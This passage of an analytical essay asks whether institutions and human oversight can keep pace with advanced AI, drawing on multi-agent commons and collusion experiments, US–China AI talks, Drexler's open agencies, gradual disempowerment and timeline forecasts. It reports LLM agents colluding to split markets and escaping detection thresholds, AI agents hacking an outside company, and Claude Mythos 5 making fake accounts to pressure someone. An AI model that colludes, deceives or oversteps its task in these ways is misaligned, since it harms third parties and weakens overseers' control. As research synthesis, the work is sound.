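AI representatives would also have to cooperate with one another. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents running on the same model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons will grow back to 100. If they take more, the stock shrinks and may collapse. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk.

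Most of the models never made the shared resource last. The best model, GPT-4o, made it last in 53.3% of runs across fishing, grazing and pollution versions of the game. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four cooperating agents, the figure fell to 33.3%. Agents that could talk to each other overused the resource 21% less than agents that could not.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave a harder fishing game to eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 tons a round, from its catch or savings, or it starved and left the game. In half the runs, agents could also write laws as short programs, such as limits on catches. They saw a preview of each law's effects and voted on it. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

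| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35 tons) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

On the plentiful lake, the newer models seem better than those of 2024. Without laws, the fish lasted in 72.5% of runs, a higher share than with GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's figure includes two versions of the game that models found harder. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none without laws and 80% with them. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, yet on average fewer than two of its five agents survived. The overall gain from laws could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21).

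The smallest lake could feed only four agents. Agents often proposed laws that removed an agent, but when the preview named the victim, only 1.6% of these laws passed. Rehm then replayed a single vote many times. The law passed 8% of the time when it would remove a named agent immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later, which the preview did not show. The difference remained even when voters could read the full program. An institution whose members vote on AI-written rules from a preview of their immediate effects could make the same mistake.

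Starting with a reserve worked better than arguing about who should leave. When the group began with 100 tons in a common treasury, it avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, and all five agents stayed in ten of those. When one agent could pass laws without the others' agreement, the group avoided starvation in only six runs.

Other games give less reason to expect stronger models to cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to free-ride, benefiting from others' contributions without making their own. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that they also tended to avoid paying to punish free-riders, which reduced both individual and group earnings. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they have nothing to lose by coordinating. A model that reasons better can more reliably predict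 that overfishing will empty the lake, but it can also work out that it would gain by taking an extra ton if the others hold back.

Large anonymous groups make this temptation worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies for users who asked for either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. One game doubles each unit a player contributes and splits the result equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Each player ends with 2 units if everyone contributes, but keeps only 1 if nobody does.

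Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. Groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish and achieved only 4% to 23% of the possible range of welfare across three games, compared with 57% to 91% for groups of four. The agents could not talk or identify who had cheated, though real systems could allow both. But people could have read every strategy before using it and found nothing alarming, because the harm appeared only when many agents interacted.

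### Collusion and enforceable rules

Cooperation between agents can also harm others. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation could help criminals, exclude outsiders and let firms collude, and that the skills it requires are close to those used for coercion. Collusion does not require an agreement, as Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 when simple learning algorithms arrived at high prices without communicating.

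Lin and colleagues found something similar with language models in 2024. Two AI-run firms each decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could not message each other, but both could see past output and prices. In all ten reported runs in which each firm had lower costs for a different product, they divided the market, each dominating one product.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this game to compare a written ban with enforced rules. They ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both against themselves and against one another. Under the ban, each firm's instructions prohibited collusion. Under the enforced rules, a program watched market shares and output and could issue warnings, fine a firm between 35% and 100% of a round's profits, or suspend it. Firms that returned to competing could recover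 their good standing. Each condition had 90 runs:

| Rules | Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban hardly helped, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. To deter a firm that cares only about profit, the probability of detection times the fine has to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. The same rule applies when the threat of losing a licence is used to deter a lenient verifier. If colluding earns a firm an extra $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine has to be at least $4,000.

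Deterrence was far from complete. The program issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so it seems to have corrected a lot of collusion only after the collusion had begun. Its detector relied on market concentration and specialisation, the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents might have learned to collude in ways that affected neither sign, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage gaming. They tested only two firms at a time, in a market where everyone could see all the output.

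Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, turn this into a general proposal. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a model may develop goals its developers did not intend, override its safety rules when they get in the way, or drift into collusion with other agents. They would therefore place agents under a public "governance graph", a machine-readable set of rules that specifies who may act, what monitors can observe and the penalty for each violation. This approach mainly tries to make it in agents' interest to obey, whereas Blycha and colleagues' register of agents checks each act against the law.

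The proposal depends on detection improving as agents become more capable. If a more capable agent cut its chance of detection from 25% to 1%, the penalty needed to deter a $1,000 gain would rise from $4,000 to $100,000. A firm worth less than that could not pay, and a fine might have no effect on an agent that did not care about money. Enforceable rules are therefore promising for today's trading agents, but people would still need to understand what a highly capable system is doing.

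### The American–Chinese incident channel

No controller has the power to fine states. The United States and China nevertheless agreed in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications. However, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

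The main obstacle here was communication. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and disrupted hospitals in the other, neither government would want the accident mistaken for an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, which led to the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Dafoe and colleagues cite the hotline as an example of faster messages helping cooperation. AI could speed up a modern channel further by translating reports and helping to trace an incident to its source.

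Governments also have to believe what they hear through the channel. A state that had launched an attack could call it an accident, and one that had suffered a real accident might stay silent to protect its secrets. Willingness to talk was also uneven. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails. The channel is still probably the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because neither side has to give up a capability.

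### The understanding on human control

According to China's account of the September talks, it wanted AI to remain "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump and Xi appear to have gone further when they met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

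Verification would be the main obstacle to this understanding. A missile silo shows up in a satellite photograph, but a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chooses its target, and a software update could switch between the two overnight. In the weapons game's terms, cheating might go unnoticed for far more than six rounds. A commander who expected a faster enemy to cheat would then have a strong reason to cheat first.

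Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tools such as tamper-proof recordings and cryptographic methods that let a party share one fact while hiding the rest might help. A weapon could in principle record that an officer had approved each strike, and inspectors could check the record without learning the target. States would still have to let inspectors confirm that every weapon carried the recorder, and the record would not show whether the officer had exercised judgement. People often followed a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and an officer with seconds to decide might defer to the weapon in the same way.

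Both governments have skilled lawyers who could draft a clearer definition of "human involvement", as an AI mediator easily could. The lack of a text therefore more likely reflects reluctance to be bound than difficulty in drafting.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

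Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, leaving the 128 countries involved to keep talking until 2028. After 13 years, these governments know one another's positions well, so conflicting interests probably explain the result, and better drafting or translation is unlikely to have changed it.

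However, fear of cheating can look like a conflict of interests. A state might refuse a ban because it expects its rivals to break it secretly, even though it would prefer that everyone complied. Better detection could change that state's position. But suppose a state expects to win an arms race, so that unrestrained competition is worth 4 points a round to it instead of 1. It would reject an agreement worth 3 points even if inspectors caught every violation immediately.

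Other governments could find out which kind of state is objecting by asking what verification it would accept in exchange for a binding ban. If no amount were enough, they would have to change what it stood to gain, for example by offering trade or security guarantees. AI could help negotiators search for such a bargain, much as a full treasury gave Rehm's agents an alternative to exile, but somebody would still have to provide whatever was offered.

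## Arguments and expert opinion: can institutions keep up at all?

No trial can yet show whether institutions could keep up with AI systems far more capable than any person, so people argue from general principles. Sceptics give four separate reasons for doubt, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Whether ordinary minds add up to a better one

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out his argument with two examples. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have searched its staff for the strongest player, but it would have played little better than that person and would have lost to the world champion. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because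 the work divides into parts. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design.

An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to a group of people, if they can never find a better way to reach its goals than the one it takes. Yudkowsky's test is whether outsiders can see the agent's mistakes. They often can with corporations, but ordinary players can't with top chess programs. If corporations were efficient, a good contract would be enough to get the best nuclear plant that people could imagine. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains that corporate mistakes last because a trader who spots a foolish strategy usually can't profit by correcting it, whereas one who spots an overpriced share can profit by selling it, which corrects the price.

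This is a strong argument against calling corporations superintelligent, but a weaker one against their overseeing a superintelligence, because an overseer doesn't have to be efficient, and courts, voters and rivals can correct an institution whose mistakes are visible. In a discussion on AI Impacts, one commenter adds that efficiency is relative, so history may offer useful cases in which people set limits on an institution that later outgrew them. People who write a constitution do something like this.

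Those cases are imperfect precedents, however, because limits on corporations have always worked partly through the people inside them, and an AI system may contain no such people. As Arbital points out, even tobacco companies consist of people, who would refuse to help kill everyone, and an executive who breaks the law may go to prison.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler replies more ambitiously that institutions need not rely on ordinary minds alone. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that superintelligent abilities could arrive as a large collection of bounded services instead of one agent with its own goals. If the task were to design a bridge, one service would turn the client's wishes into a specification, others would propose and simulate designs, and others would look for flaws. People would choose among the surviving designs. An institution could then draw on a better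 kind of thinking than its own members can supply, much as a firm without lawyers can get legal advice from outside.

In the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this with the space programme, which reached the Moon even though no single person understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole. He calls such arrangements "open agencies" and expects rival planners, critics and monitors to make the whole more trustworthy than any of its parts.

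The comparison with the Moon landings is only partly convincing, because somebody understood each part of the spacecraft. An open agency might have parts that no person understood, and critics built on the same model as the planners could share their blind spots. People may also prefer agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that Drexler says little about when they would, and companies already give AI agents tasks that last a day or more. Most of these tasks are bounded, as he expected, but the UK AI Security Institute's cyber exercise was also bounded, and Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts during it to pressure a stranger.

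The difference in quality would exist whether there were one superior system or many, but Arbital's more alarming claims assume that one system dominates. A corporation is surrounded by other corporations, governments and customers of similar ability, whereas an AI project with a two-month lead might do so much thinking in that time that nobody could catch up. If several systems stayed roughly equal in ability, people could use each to check the others.

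### Rivals who do not wait for approval

Competition makes it hard for companies to keep requiring human approval, even if no single AI system dominates and every system does what it is told. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly predicts that once a program can repair a security flaw in seconds, a company will see the human approval step as a bottleneck and remove it.

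Suppose two firms each need 30 days of work to improve a product, and one of them then spends three days on human review. AI speeds up the work but not the review:

| Speed of the work | Careful firm's cycle | Rival's cycle | Rival's improvements for each one by the careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 days | 30 days | 1.1 |
| 10 times faster | 6 days | 3 days | 2 |
| 100 times faster | 3.3 days | 0.3 days | 11 |

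The limit set by serial work also applies to competition between firms. A firm can survive a 10% handicap if customers value its care, but it could hardly survive an elevenfold one.

Those who lose out might get little warning. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how AI progress changes firms and finds two possible patterns. In one, firms mix people and machines, and the human share falls smoothly. In the other, the industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, and the human-only firms can disappear all at once when machine production becomes cheaper. A regulator tracking employment in such an industry could see steady figures until shortly before the collapse.

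Drexler answers that most human involvement need not cause delay. He distinguishes participation, where people act inside the process, from guidance, where they set its goals and assess its results, and monitoring, where they watch for trouble. Only participation delays the work. The careful firm could set goals once a month and let reviewers watch while the AI carried on. But at the highest speed in the table, the AI would finish 100 improvements between monthly meetings, so reviewers would have only a tenth of the three days they used to spend on each one.

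His claim is also mainly about basic AI research, which he thinks need not directly affect the outside world. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against this, because OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company while they were still under development.

He is more persuasive on strategy. Instant decisions are an advantage in missile defence and high-speed trading, but the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy still allows for a swift response. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also offer leaders excellent options. But this works only as long as leaders make the strategic decisions. In a border clash, a series of automated tactical responses could commit a country to war before its leaders had made any decision.

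Another reply is that the race will be slower than the table suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect it to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. Slides for Narayanan's talk of the same title separate inventing a method, such as language models, from building products that use it and from the slow process of adopting those products and adapting to them. A better model speeds up only the invention. A hospital that bought one tomorrow, like any of its competitors, would still have to retrain staff, satisfy its insurers and rewrite its procedures.

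This view is about how fast society changes, so it is easy to misjudge from headlines about what AI can do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who came to accept the view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it. The finding that AI raised coding activity much more than software releases supports it.

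AI laboratories are the worrying exception, because they use their own models without waiting for customers or regulators, and a lapse in oversight could matter most in their work. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that the profit motive, along with rivalry between the United States and China, could remove obstacles elsewhere. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the claim that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. This objection has some support, since today's tools for reading models' internal activity are unreliable.

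Dropping review can also cost a firm money by making accidents more likely. Suppose it raises a firm's profit by 10% a year, and a serious accident would do damage worth five years' profit. If the firm has to pay for all the damage, dropping review is profitable only if it adds less than two percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident (0.1 / 5). If outsiders bear four fifths of the damage, the limit rises to ten points. Liability law can therefore change who wins the race between companies. It has much less effect on armies, because no court can reliably make a government pay.

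### Signing without deciding

An institution can lose control of its decisions even if a human signs off on each one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using an AI targeting system in wartime approved its output in as little as twenty seconds. They reportedly mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic of the target, and neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the target.

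AI companies are moving in a similar direction, though they have much more time available. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. The definition does not require the person to understand the result. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Boris Cherny, who created the company's programming tool Claude Code, has described the next stage as one in which Claude would start most of the agents itself and people would step in only when something looked wrong.

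In 2024, scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless if the people giving it don't understand what they are approving, so a laboratory could follow the wording of this rule and still defeat its purpose.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for a process in which reviewers come to trust the system too much, tire of repeated requests for approval, and eventually lose the skills they would need to judge its work. This can go on long before anything visibly fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and that training did little to prevent it. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's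 1983 observation that reliable automation leaves people only the rare, difficult cases, for which they have had the least practice.

Slow adoption would not necessarily prevent this. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Even if a company took twenty years to reach that point, its chief executive could still end up only signing off on the AI's decisions.

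The best reply is that an overseer with a veto and good checks doesn't need to be as skilled as the system it oversees. *AI as Normal Technology* lists several kinds of control that don't depend on someone approving each decision, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, for example, halts trading when prices fall too far, even if nobody knows why they fell. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

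How good the checks must be depends on how harmful the bad decisions are. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful. Reviewers who stop 80% of the harmful proposals and 5% of the good ones will block 16 harmful and 49 good. Their veto is worth having if the average harmful proposal does more than about three times as much harm as the average good one does good, even if the reviewers couldn't write any of the proposals themselves. But if they are so rushed that they catch only 10% of the harmful proposals, they block two of those and still block 49 good ones. The veto is then worth having only if the harm is more than about 25 times the benefit, and managers could reasonably argue for abolishing it.

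This reply therefore succeeds only if an institution protects its reviewers' time and independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends allocating human attention according to the stakes. Approving each decision gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. Watching for exceptions is quicker, but reviewers become less vigilant over time. Setting goals and reviewing overall results works at any scale but reveals harm to individuals late. A benefits office could, for example, let AI pay small claims, have staff watch for unusual patterns, and require a person to decide every case involving a large sum or a vulnerable claimant. Circuit breakers don't depend on vigilance, but they stop only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated.

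Drexler adds a way to make the AI's advice less manipulative: developers can train the adviser only on how well a plan does once a client has adopted it. Suppose a plan would gain 100 points if adopted, and an honest description has a 60% chance of persuading the client, while an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. If developers trained the adviser on the results it brings about, the honest description would score 60 points on average and the exaggerated one 90. Under Drexler's method both score 100, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler concedes that competition may undo this, because companies sell more of whatever advice clients like best.

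Even perfectly honest and obedient AI advisers would not solve the whole problem. A minister who no longer understands pensions can tell her AI adviser only in the vaguest terms what she wants from a pension reform, so the adviser will have to decide the rest.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues' central argument is that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need people in order to function. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income, so companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. That need has encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights.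 According to Kulveit and colleagues, investment in education under autocratic rule in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

AI could remove employers' and governments' need for people's labour and taxes. A strike has little force if the employer can replace the strikers overnight, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies loses less by ignoring its voters. People's loss of economic power would lead to a loss of political power, since companies could use their profits to lobby against laws that protect human jobs. All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner and no system dominated the rest.

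People might still live well for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. The first could hide the approach of the second, because the economy would look healthy by the usual measures.

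Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, says that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live on oil instead of their citizens' work, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so those two countries look more like cases of relative disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive such a change.

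The paper proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The revenue could replace lost wages, but the state would then depend on AI for its income, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The tax would help most if citizens had a legal right to the revenue and governments could not easily revoke that right.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case against the argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and computers and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned money for themselves, governments could tax it. Power would become extremely concentrated in a few people, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would want to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time if they were losing it.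 The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The factor of ten is one writer's rough guess, but the reasoning behind it is a sound reply to claims about human extinction. It does little to defend public institutions, because a court or parliament that served only a few dozen owners would have failed everyone else, and the essay largely accepts that this could happen.

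The same essay describes how even the owners might lose. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are slightly misaligned but give their users an advantage. People who refuse to use these systems make less money and lose influence, while those who use them gradually adopt beliefs that justify using them, for example that an AI system has every right to spend resources on its own goals.

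A sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that moves towards disaster without serious opposition. People have organised against technologies before and changed how governments and companies used them. The Fields medallists' declaration is a small example. Jedlička is not reassured, because he thinks the reaction could include major social conflict.

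Both sides may be right at different times. Resistance has often worked because those in power needed the people who resisted, so it would have the best chance while employers and governments still depend on human work. But the drift could begin during that period. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, their output could move away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

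*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Institutions could therefore pursue a more modest goal than staying ahead of AI, which is to keep enough trained staff, legal powers and independent records to reverse a decision to delegate to AI, much as a city that hires a private water company can keep the right to take the pipes back.

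### What researchers and forecasters expect

Expert opinion is most relevant to how soon these arguments might be tested, and much of it concerns the automation of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) explains why such automation could widen the gap between the oversight AI needs and the oversight it gets. Faster progress would create more work to check, while companies might employ fewer researchers to check it, and the results might use mathematics that people find hard to follow. A handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities.

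Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers (56%) ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. The researchers were also ranking risks, so their answers don't give a probability that people will lose control. Some doubted that anyone could define a useful red line. One said that the more concrete a line became, the less it had to do with the abstract worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster.

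Deferring to prominent experts does not settle the matter. Jedlička notes that Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, all pioneers of modern AI, hold views ranging from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly estimates when AI will reach precisely defined milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

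The change in November was much larger. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

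These forecasters study the subject closely, but they are few and rely on much the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent judges would. The AI Futures Project's main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such estimates are imprecise, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed. Kokotajlo's median had also moved by more than a year in a single quarter, so it could easily move again in either direction.

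The answer also depends on how "highly capable AI" is defined. An AI system that can replace a laboratory's best researchers has not yet replaced doctors, judges or civil servants, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that to take much longer. But the laboratory's own overseers would have to keep up with the system immediately.

### Less time to adapt

The November forecast is easiest to appreciate next to the time that institutions have recently needed. The dates in this table assume that any new work starts in January 2027:

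| Task | Time needed | Ready at the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Building a test as hard as the UK's Zero Energy cyber range | 5 months | June 2027 |
| Starting most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, if Congress passed it at once | 18 months | July 2028 |
| Drafting UN rules on autonomous weapons, already under way | 2 years | November 2028 |
| Changing one number in a rule, as with the American limit on fine particles in the air | 3 years | January 2030 |

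If AI that could replace the best AI researchers arrived at the end of 2028, the first three would be ready, though governments would still have to adopt the UN text. If it arrived at the end of 2027, only the cyber test would be ready, and a new American regulator would still be hiring.

A slower loss of influence would not necessarily leave much more time. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" means only slower than a sudden takeover, and might still mean a handful of years.

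Forecasts of short timelines favour measures that institutions can take with powers they already have. A government could extend an existing agency's access to AI laboratories while legislators debate a new one. It could also write emergency rules in advance that would take effect only if a company automated most of its research, so they would do little harm if the forecast were wrong. However, somebody would still have to decide when a company had crossed that threshold, which supports the researchers who doubted red lines.

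Forecasts can also change what happens. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A laboratory that expects a rival to automate research in 2027 has a reason to drop its own reviews first. The same expectation also gives a government a reason to order the deliberate slowdown that the AI Futures Project left out of its forecast.
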